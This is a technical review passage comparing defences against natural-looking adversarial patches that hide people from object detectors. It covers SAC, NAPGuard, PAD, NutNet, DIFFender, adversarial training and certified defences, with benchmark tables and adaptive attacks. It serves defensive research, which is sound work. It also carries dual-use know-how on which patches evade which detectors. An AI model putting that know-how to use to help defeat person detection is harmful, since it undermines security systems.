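Zheng and colleagues measured how well a defence locates the patch and how well the object detector then finds people. They selected 1,000 photographs from two public collections and pasted a patch onto every person. Repeating this with 94 patches gave 94,000 images. All the patches came from white-box attacks.

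To measure location, they compared the pixels that a defence marked with the true patch pixels. Their overlap score is

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\sum_n TP_n}{\sum_n (TP_n+FP_n+FN_n)}$$

In image $n$, $TP_n$ is the number of patch pixels the defence marked, $FP_n$ is the number of other pixels it marked, and $FN_n$ is the number of patch pixels it missed. If a patch has 1,000 pixels and the defence marks 500 of them plus 100 background pixels, the overlap is 500/1,100, or about 45 percent.

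The table gives both the AP for detecting people and the overlap as percentages. NAPGuard is Wu and colleagues' own detector, designed for natural-looking patches. PAD uses a general-purpose segmentation model, DIFFender uses a diffusion model, and NutNet uses a network that learns to reproduce clean images.

| Defence | Person AP, AdvPatch | Person AP, GNAP | Overlap, AdvPatch | Overlap, GNAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
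| None | 33.89 | 73.48 | n/a | n/a |
| SAC | 52.37 | 73.47 | 20.92 | 0.07 |
| Ad-YOLO | 57.34 | 75.48 | 17.85 | 4.61 |
| NAPGuard | 74.36 | 81.26 | 65.18 | 10.59 |
| DIFFender | 51.59 | 67.51 | 8.34 | 13.80 |
| PAD | 68.36 | 83.15 | 21.35 | 25.45 |
| NutNet | 72.32 | 80.50 | 20.80 | 38.86 |

SAC raised AP by 18.48 points under the conventional patch (AdvPatch) but did not raise it under the GAN patch (GNAP). The object detectors still found many more people under GNAP, with an AP of 73.47 compared with 52.37 under AdvPatch. AP was higher under GNAP with all six defences, so the GAN patch did less harm even when the defence failed to find it.

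A defence can detect a patch and still raise AP only slightly. Without any patch, the detectors averaged 92.70 AP. The GAN patch lowered this by only 19.22 points, compared with 58.81 for AdvPatch, so a defence could recover at most 19.22 points against the GAN patch. Even a perfect defence would recover somewhat less, because a painted-over patch still covers part of the person.

Overlap scores help distinguish patches that a detector missed from patches that did little damage. SAC's overlap fell from 20.92 percent on AdvPatch to 0.07 percent on GNAP, so it missed the GAN patch. NutNet located the GAN patch much better than it located AdvPatch, with an overlap of 38.86 percent compared with 20.80 percent. But its gain was only 7.02 points on the GAN patch, compared with 38.43 on AdvPatch, mainly because there was less damage to repair. PAD's results follow the same pattern.

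DIFFender also located GNAP better than it located AdvPatch, but it left AP 5.97 points lower than with no defence. It also lowered AP by 6.15 points on photographs without patches, so the loss probably comes from DIFFender damaging the images.

Overlap alone doesn't show how much of the patch a defence covers. If a defence marks all 1,000 pixels of a patch along with 3,000 background pixels, it removes the patch completely but has an overlap of only 25 percent. PAD often marks too much background, which may explain how it can restore detection well despite a modest overlap.

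GNAP's weakness in this benchmark may not be typical. Zheng and colleagues list a separate GNAP patch for each of the 11 detectors, but also write that they adopted the dog pattern shown in the original paper. If they used one ready-made picture, most detectors were tested on a patch that was not optimised against them. Hu and colleagues, who trained their patches against each detector, reduced AP to between 8.67 and 42.47, although they used different photographs and scored AP differently.

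A stronger GAN patch can reverse the ranking. Let $a_N$ and $a_C$ be the AP under a natural-looking and a conventional patch without a defence, and $r_N$ and $r_C$ the gains from the defence. The natural-looking patch ends up more harmful if

$$r_C-r_N>a_N-a_C$$

In the benchmark, the conventional patch did 39.59 points more damage than the GAN patch without a defence. SAC recovered 18.49 points more against the conventional patch than against the GAN patch, which was too little to close that gap, so the conventional patch remained more harmful. In the YOLOv2 test from *Diffusion to Confusion*, the conventional patch's lead without a defence was 9.38 points, and SAC recovered 17.59 points more against it than against the GAN patch, which showed a dog. With SAC in place, the GAN patch therefore did more harm, leaving AP at 16.32 compared with 24.53 for the conventional patch. An attacker who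 expected SAC would have done better with the GAN patch in that test.

### Fine detail or unfamiliar patches?

Researchers disagree about why these patches are hard to find. One explanation involves spatial frequency. Low frequencies describe an image's broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe its edges and fine texture. Wu and colleagues argue that the part of a patch that fools the targeted detector lies mainly in the high frequencies. In natural-looking patches, these resemble the high frequencies of the surroundings, so a patch detector has fewer differences to use.

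The evidence is a plot of the frequencies in clean images, images with AdvPatch and images with GNAP. At high frequencies, the GNAP images resemble the clean ones more closely than the AdvPatch images do. But the plot compares only one attack of each kind, and because a patch fills just part of the image, much of the plotted signal comes from the background.

Zheng and colleagues plotted the frequencies for five attacks and found little difference between natural-looking and conventional patches at the high end. They found the same for patches made for three different detectors. This broader test counts against the idea that natural-looking patches generally have unusual high frequencies.

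Neither analysis rules out that fine detail affects detection. Both plots show how much detail a patch has at each frequency, but not where that detail is or what shape it takes. A photograph of fur and a field of coloured swirls could produce similar curves, yet a neural network could still process them quite differently. Neither study reports the more direct test of changing only a patch's fine detail and measuring whether patch detectors then find it more often.

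Zheng and colleagues instead blame a difference in data distribution, meaning that natural-looking patches produce a different overall range of images. They measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two collections of images. The image classifier Inception turns every image into a list of features. FID then compares the averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ of the two collections and their covariances $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, which describe how the features vary together:

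$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

For a single feature, the distance is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If two collections have averages of 0 and 3 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the distance between them is 9 + 1 = 10. Identical collections have a distance of zero.

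The first two columns of figures below give FID from clean images. The last two are averages calculated from Zheng and colleagues' figures for three conventional attacks (AdvPatch, T-SEA and TC-EGA).

| Detector attacked | Clean to AdvPatch | Clean to GNAP | Between conventional attacks | GNAP to conventional attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDETR | 102.35 | 112.14 | 78.5 | 125.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 91.39 | 158.93 | 66.5 | 154.7 |
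| YOLOv2 | 100.63 | 99.83 | 122.6 | 117.5 |

Measured by FID, GNAP images are no closer to clean images than AdvPatch images are. The distances are almost the same on YOLOv2, and the GNAP images are much farther away on Faster R-CNN. The FID scores therefore do not support the simple explanation that patch detectors miss a GAN patch because it makes the image look more like an ordinary photograph.

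The last two columns fit a different explanation. On DDETR and Faster R-CNN, the conventional attacks resemble one another more than they resemble GNAP. A network trained on some conventional patches would then detect other conventional patches more easily than the dog patch. YOLOv2 is an exception, mostly because TC-EGA produces adversarial textures that differ greatly from the other conventional attacks there.

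The TC-EGA patch for YOLOv2 is not natural-looking, yet it also got past Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, which supports the idea that unfamiliarity matters. With NAPGuard in place, YOLOv2's AP was 47.48 under TC-EGA, compared with 68.44 under AdvPatch and 72.87 under T-SEA.

FID is limited evidence for why detectors miss these patches. The GAN patches depict a dog, and the Inception network used to compute FID is usually trained on ImageNet, which includes more than a hundred breeds of dog. Pasting a dog onto every person could therefore shift Inception's features a great deal for reasons unrelated to the attack. A harmless picture of a dog would have been a useful control, but the comparison doesn't include one. A difference in FID also doesn't identify the feature that a patch detector fails to recognise, which could still be a fine texture.

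Retraining a patch detector tests more directly whether it misses patches because they are unfamiliar. The appendix to *Diffusion to Confusion* reports training SAC further on 10,000 photographs, each with one of 1,000 diffusion patches. With SAC in use, this raised YOLOv2's AP under the main diffusion patch from 11.62 to 29.19. The gain of 17.57 points is close to the 21.85-point gain that the original SAC achieved against a conventional patch. The appendix describes the patch's loss of attack strength as slight, but AP more than doubled. The patch and SAC's design were unchanged, so SAC's earlier failure came largely from its original training. Zheng and colleagues likewise improved SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard by retraining them on a wider range of patches.

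Their overlap scores show the same pattern. On GNAP, overlap fell sharply for SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, the three networks trained to recognise patches, but rose for PAD, DIFFender and NutNet, which use other methods. The diffusion patch was harder to locate than AdvPatch for all six defences, as measured by overlap. But the drop was about 94 percent for SAC, 90 percent for Ad-YOLO and 46 percent for NAPGuard, compared with 7 to 37 percent for the other three.

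## Defences that hold up better against natural-looking patches

A patch detector can learn to find natural-looking patches, as SAC did after further training on diffusion patches. Other defences detect signs of a patch that do not depend on a noisy appearance, or make the object detector itself harder to fool. The hardest test for any defence is an adaptive attack, which is optimised to get past that defence.

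### Training on natural-looking patches

Wu and colleagues built their defence, NAPGuard, from a YOLOv5 network that draws boxes around patches and nothing else. Because they locate the harmful part of a patch in its fine detail, they also train the network on sharpened copies of the images, in which patch and surroundings are harder to tell apart:

$$G(x)=x-\nabla^2 x$$

The Laplacian $\nabla^2 x$ compares each pixel with its neighbours. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.6 and its four neighbours have 0.5, the Laplacian is $4(0.5)-4(0.6)=-0.4$, and the sharpened pixel has a brightness of 1.0. Sharpening doesn't change uniform areas.

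The pattern alignment loss then compares the network's internal features $F$ for each image and its sharpened copy:

$$L_p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|F(x_i)-F(G(x_i))\|^2$$

A network that relied on the patch being busier than its surroundings would produce quite different features for the original and sharpened images. The loss term $L_p$ penalises that difference, which favours cues that remain after sharpening. The full objective is $(1-\alpha)L_d+\alpha L_a+\beta L_p$, where $L_d$ is the usual detection loss on the original images and $L_a$ is the same loss on the sharpened ones.

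During use, NAPGuard also blurs natural detail in each image so that harmful detail stands out. It removes the high frequencies to get a soft version of the image, then blurs the original wherever the soft version is more than two standard deviations brighter than average. This rule selects bright areas, such as a white wall, whether or not they contain much natural detail.

The table gives AP for finding patches.

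| Version | GAN patches | Diffusion patches | LAP (cartoons) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain YOLOv5 | 68.00 | 54.48 | 36.23 | 52.90 |
| With sharpened copies only | 78.96 | 91.14 | 52.44 | 74.18 |
| With alignment loss only | 81.03 | 90.25 | 67.93 | 79.74 |
| With both | 88.00 | 98.59 | 86.13 | 90.91 |
| With both, plus blurring in use | 88.27 | 98.66 | 86.07 | 91.00 |

Training accounts for 38.01 of the 38.10 points gained, and blurring accounts for the other 0.09. The blur only mixes each pixel with its immediate neighbours, and Wu and colleagues found that varying its strength twentyfold changed the average by less than a tenth of a point.

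NAPGuard also detected patches that were not in its training images. The only natural-looking patches in those images were two GAN dogs, which appeared in about 460 of the 5,617. It scored 95.21 and 99.03 on those dogs, and an average of 88.36 on seven other GAN patches, ranging from 68.17 for a penguin to 98.94 for a bulbul. None of the diffusion or cartoon patches were in the training images. The training method helped much less with other base networks. With YOLOv3, the score on GAN patches rose only from 70.59 to 72.69.

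The test also doesn't show whether the network learned to detect adversarial patches or just pasted squares of any kind. Wu and colleagues pasted every patch onto its photograph digitally and did not paste in harmless pictures for comparison.

Zheng and colleagues trained NAPGuard on the same collection but tested it on their own patches, where its masks overlapped the GAN patch (GNAP) by only 10.59 percent and the diffusion patch (DM-NAP) by 35.01 percent. These figures are not directly comparable with AP, because AP includes boxes at every confidence level, while the overlap depends on which pixels the defence marks at one fixed setting. A low-confidence box can therefore raise AP without becoming part of the mask.

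Still, an AP of 88.27 means that NAPGuard found at least 88 percent of the GAN patches in Wu and colleagues' test, with boxes that overlapped them by at least half. Even if each box covered only half its patch, the pixel overlap would be about 44 percent, unless there were many false alarms. The drop to 10.59 percent suggests that the fixed setting discarded many correct boxes, or that the new patches and photographs were harder.

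Zheng and colleagues then retrained NAPGuard on their own, larger collection. This raised AP for detecting people from 78.96 to 85.42 under GNAP and from 71.37 to 85.71 under DM-NAP. They report an average gain of 15.09 points from retraining SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, but the average gain on the two natural-looking attacks was only 8.13. Both of these attacks were in the training data, so the gains don't show how well the defences would work against an unfamiliar natural-looking patch. The retrained NAPGuard gained about 21 points against two conventional attacks that were not in the training data.

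More training data does not always help. When Zheng and colleagues trained NAPGuard on Apricot, an older collection of 1,011 images, AP under one of those conventional attacks fell from 52.21 to 43.85.

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, measured the effect of familiarity more directly. They trained simple classifiers to decide whether an image contained a patch, using one of ten patches at a time. On new images with the same patch, the best combination was right about 99 percent of the time. On images with the other nine patches, the best averages were 79.9 and 76.9 percent on two collections of photographs. On one collection, accuracy on unfamiliar patches ranged from 73 to 86 percent depending on which patch the classifier had learned from. These patches attack image classifiers and are not designed to look natural, and the study includes no adaptive attack.

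Wu and colleagues do not report an adaptive attack on NAPGuard either. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, tried one by penalising conventional patches that NAPGuard could find. The detector Faster R-CNN then had an AP of 47.00 with NAPGuard, compared with 36.99 under a conventional patch with no defence. SAC reached 57.72 in the same test, although it was much weaker than NAPGuard in Zheng and colleagues' main benchmark. SAC's higher score may partly reflect how it was attacked, because the attack used only a rough estimate of its gradients. Even so, NAPGuard's good results against ordinary attacks are a poor guide to how it would do against an attacker who prepares for it.

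### Cues that do not depend on noise

PAD needs no example patches. It looks for two properties that any added picture might have. Semantic independence means the region has little to do with its surroundings, such as a dog in the middle of a plain shirt. Spatial heterogeneity means the region differs in quality from the rest of the image, because someone made it separately and pasted it in. PAD combines the two signals and turns them into a mask using the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network for outlining objects.

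Neither property requires garish colours. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, PAD was the best of six defences against both GNAP and DM-NAP. Against DM-NAP, it raised average precision (AP) for detecting people from 71.23 to 84.59.

These tests were digital. According to *PAD* (2024), its spatial heterogeneity cue tends to work better on digital patches and its semantic independence cue on printed ones. A camera records a printed patch together with the rest of the scene, so the difference in image quality between them largely disappears. PAD then has to rely more on semantic independence, which many harmless shirt prints also have.

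PAD fell behind several other defences in Zheng and colleagues' physical tests. It found the printed patches but often marked the people as patches too, and the object detector then missed those people. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, so one second of video at 25 frames a second would take more than 12 minutes to process.

PAD held up well against an adaptive attack, but the attack was indirect. Zheng and colleagues could not trace gradients through the segmentation model, so they optimised patches to match their surroundings in content and quality. An attacker who could estimate those gradients better might do more damage.

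*I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced NutNet, which learns what ordinary images look like and treats anything else as a patch. Its core is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reproduce it. A network trained only on clean photographs would learn to copy every input, including patches. Lin and colleagues therefore also paste blocks of random noise into the training photographs and train the network to output meaningless noise for those blocks instead of copying them.

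In use, NutNet cuts the image into small blocks, for example 13 pixels square, and reproduces each one separately, because a patch fills only a small part of a whole image but can fill an entire block. It marks a block if the average difference between the block and its reproduction is too large. Within marked blocks, it covers only the pixels that differ a lot from the reproduction, so the mask can follow the shape of the patch. The network has about 5,000 parameters and adds roughly 8 percent to the detector's running time.

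Lin and colleagues tested NutNet on the GAN patches made by Hu and colleagues. The table gives AP for detecting people, averaged over two tests, one with simulated blur, rotation and shifts and one without.

| Detector | No patch | GAN patch, no defence | With LGS | With NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 84.7 | 55.7 | 46.9 | 67.9 |
| YOLOv3 | 96.1 | 46.0 | 48.5 | 76.6 |
| YOLOv4 | 95.5 | 84.4 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
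| Faster R-CNN | 96.1 | 76.0 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

NutNet helped most on YOLOv3, where it recovered 30.6 points. LGS did slightly better than NutNet on YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN, where the patches did less damage. On YOLOv2 with NutNet in place, the GAN patch was still more harmful than the conventional patch of Thys and colleagues, with an AP of 67.9 compared with about 78.

Lin and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, which rewarded conventional patches that NutNet could reproduce well. When the attack put a lot of weight on evading NutNet, the patches became weak. Without any defence, YOLOv3's AP was 63.0 under such a patch, compared with 20.6 under the original. With less weight on evasion, the patch lowered the undefended detector's AP to 42.9, but NutNet restored it to 76.9. The gradients for fooling the detector and for evading NutNet conflicted throughout the optimisation, much as the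 realism and attack gradients do in joint training.

This conflict may be weaker for a natural-looking patch, because a latent search starts from a picture that already resembles the photographs NutNet learned to reproduce. Lin and colleagues' adaptive test did not use a latent search. Zheng and colleagues repeated the adaptive attack and judged NutNet easier to bypass than DIFFender.

DIFFender uses a diffusion model with two text prompts, one to locate the patch and one to redraw the area. Zheng and colleagues say it resists adaptive attacks because randomness in the diffusion model makes them hard to optimise. But DIFFender gave little protection even without an adaptive attack. It lowered AP under GNAP and raised it by only 0.85 points under DM-NAP. Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild parts of it from incomplete code, so the original may work better.

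### Making the object detector harder to fool

Instead of finding the patch, a defender can train the object detector to work despite it. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss that a change $\delta$ can cause without altering any pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The outer minimum is taken over the model's weights $\theta$, which training adjusts to reduce that loss. Zhang and colleagues used a Faster R-CNN already trained this way with $\varepsilon=8/255$, a barely visible change. They added a filter, Adversarial Spectrum Defense, to deal with the stronger contrasts in patches.

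The filter measures contrast at several scales with a wavelet transform. It divides a greyscale image into blocks of two by two pixels, with brightness $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row, and computes

$$D^h=\tfrac12(b+d-a-c),\quad D^v=\tfrac12(c+d-a-b),\quad D^d=\tfrac12(a+d-b-c)$$

These measure horizontal, vertical and diagonal contrast. If the left pixels have a brightness of 0.2 and the right ones 0.8, $D^h$ is 0.6 and the other two are zero. In a uniform block, all three are zero. The filter then replaces each block with a single value proportional to its average and repeats the calculation to measure contrast over four and then eight pixels. It blurs every region where contrast is too high at any scale.

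With the filter, the hardened detector reached an AP of 89.62 to 92.67 under five of Hu and colleagues' GAN patches, compared with 96.12 without a patch. The patches were not adapted to the defence, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how the detector performed under the same patches without it, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to the filter, adversarial training or weak patches. Hu and colleagues designed at most one of the five patches to attack Faster R-CNN, and their patches for other detectors transferred poorly to it.

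Zhang and colleagues ran adaptive attacks with two kinds of adversarial clothing on rendered figures. AdvTexture is a garish repeating pattern, while AdvCaT uses only camouflage colours and looks natural. Both cover the whole outfit, so comparing them separates the effect of a natural look from the effect of patch size. The table gives AP for detecting people.

| Detector | AdvTexture, adversarial training only | AdvTexture, with filter | AdvCaT, adversarial training only | AdvCaT, with filter |
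|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 29.08 | 70.08 | 39.59 | 54.64 |
| FCOS | 30.07 | 66.60 | 18.33 | 31.77 |
| YOLOv8 | 57.39 | 67.29 | 51.42 | 53.07 |

The filter helped much less against the natural-looking AdvCaT clothing than against AdvTexture. On Faster R-CNN, it added 15.05 points under AdvCaT and 41.00 under AdvTexture, and on YOLOv8 it added 1.65 and 9.90. This is probably because camouflage colours have limited contrast, which gives the filter less to detect. The filter might also help less against a softly shaded GAN patch, but Zhang and colleagues did not optimise one against the defence.

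Their theoretical argument does not rule this out. They prove that changing each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the contrast at scale $i$ by at most $2^i\varepsilon$, and conclude that a low-contrast patch must also be a small change to the image, which adversarial training already covers. This does not follow, because a uniform black square on a white shirt has no contrast inside it but changes every pixel it covers by the maximum amount. In practice, the hardened detector still scored 92.71 against a conventional patch restricted to a narrow range of greys.

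The combination also increased the processing time per image from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds and slightly lowered the detector's average accuracy score over all object classes on ordinary photographs, from 0.374 to 0.349.

Another option is to train the object detector on adversarial patches. Training requires many patches, and *IPG* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster way to make them, called Incremental Patch Generation. The method optimises a patch on a small random sample of photographs, saves the result, then continues optimising it on a new sample. It produced 25 patches in 113 hours, whereas the usual method took 49 hours to make one. The patches were slightly weaker, with an average success rate of 60.0 percent compared with 66.9 percent.

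Lee and colleagues then trained a YOLOv5 detector on a mixture of clean and patched images. The success rate of the patches used in training fell from 62.1 to 16.2 percent. But when they made new patches to attack the retrained detector, these succeeded 58.8 percent of the time, so the detector had mostly learned to resist the particular patches it had seen.

The control test with random noise supports the same conclusion. Noise patches made the original detector miss 52.5 percent of objects and the retrained one only 17.8 percent, so retraining had taught the detector to cope with partly blocked objects. A newly optimised pattern still undid most of that benefit. The exact figures should be read with caution, because the retrained detector's precision score was much higher on images with patches (0.755) than on clean ones (0.468), which suggests that the two tests were not comparable.

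All these patches started from random noise, and Lee and colleagues did not test natural-looking ones. They describe an earlier method, Vax-a-Net, that trains an image classifier to resist patches produced by a GAN. The generator can supply new patches as the classifier improves, which addresses the problem of training on a fixed set. But Vax-a-Net protects classifiers and selects patches by how well they work, so it does not show whether this approach would stop natural-looking patches that hide people.

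### Guarantees that ignore appearance

Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no patch of a permitted kind can succeed. The usual approach is to run the detector on many copies of an image, each with a different area covered. Let $x$ be the clean image, $x'$ the same image with a patch, and $m$ a mask that is 0 in the covered area and 1 elsewhere. If the covered area contains the whole patch, then

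$$m\odot x'=m\odot x$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. The two masked copies are identical, so the detector gives the same output for both. If it finds a person in that copy, and the defence keeps the box, the patch can't hide the person. What the patch depicts plays no part in the proof, so the guarantee is the same for a dog as for coloured noise. It also covers adaptive attacks.

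The proof depends on the size and number of patches. At least one mask must cover the entire patch and still leave enough of the person visible, which is difficult when the patch is on the person's chest. ObjectSeeker, a certified defence for object detectors, draws vertical and horizontal lines across the image and covers the area on one side of each. If there is one patch to the left of a person and another to the right, no such mask can cover both without covering the person. More patches require combinations of masks, and Zheng and colleagues note that the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of patches.

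They compared certified and ordinary defences under T-SEA, a conventional patch attack. The table gives AP for people with one patch in the scene.

| Defence | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.20 | 43.67 |
| DetectorGuard (certified) | 68.50 | 70.63 |
| ObjectSeeker (certified) | 69.16 | 71.45 |
| PAD | 86.57 | 84.74 |
| NAPGuard | 87.37 | 85.92 |
| NutNet | 87.42 | 86.12 |

With two patches, ObjectSeeker's scores fell by less than half a point, while those of the three ordinary defences fell by about two to six points. The certified defences have no scores for three patches. These results cover only one particular attack. They do not show how many people the guarantee holds for, and that guarantee is the main reason to accept a lower AP.

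ObjectSeeker's results on GAN patches were much less consistent. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it gave YOLOv4 an AP of 86.3, slightly better than NutNet, but it lowered YOLOv2's AP from 55.7 to 29.1. This drop is compatible with ObjectSeeker's guarantee, which concerns people the detector misses, because covering parts of an image can also produce extra false boxes, which lower AP. On Faster R-CNN, AP fell from 96.1 to 41.1 even without a patch. Zheng and colleagues reported a much higher score on that detector, which suggests the result depends heavily on how the defence is set up. ObjectSeeker also often takes several seconds per image, which is too slow for live video.

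### False alarms on harmless pictures

A defence that finds natural-looking patches may also react to ordinary printed shirts and posters. The closest measurement of this comes from Zheng and colleagues, who ran each defence on photographs without patches. Average precision (AP) for detecting people was 92.70 with no defence, 92.68 with NAPGuard, 91.41 with PAD and 89.41 with NutNet.

These figures measure how much each defence interferes with finding people, but they could leave out most false alarms on clothing. In earlier tests on YOLOv4-tiny, an ordinary picture and a grey square impaired detection about equally. A defence could therefore paint over every printed shirt in a crowd with little effect on AP. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that false alarms on T-shirt patterns are not a major concern, because the detector can recognise a person without the pattern.

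That is reasonable if the defence only cleans up images before detection, but not if an alarm sends a guard to stop someone. Among the 20,000 printed shirts in the earlier example, a defence that reacted to 5 percent of harmless prints would cause about 1,000 false alarms for at most ten real ones. Researchers could measure the true rate by pasting unoptimised pictures from the same generator onto people in the test photographs and counting how often each defence marks those pictures.
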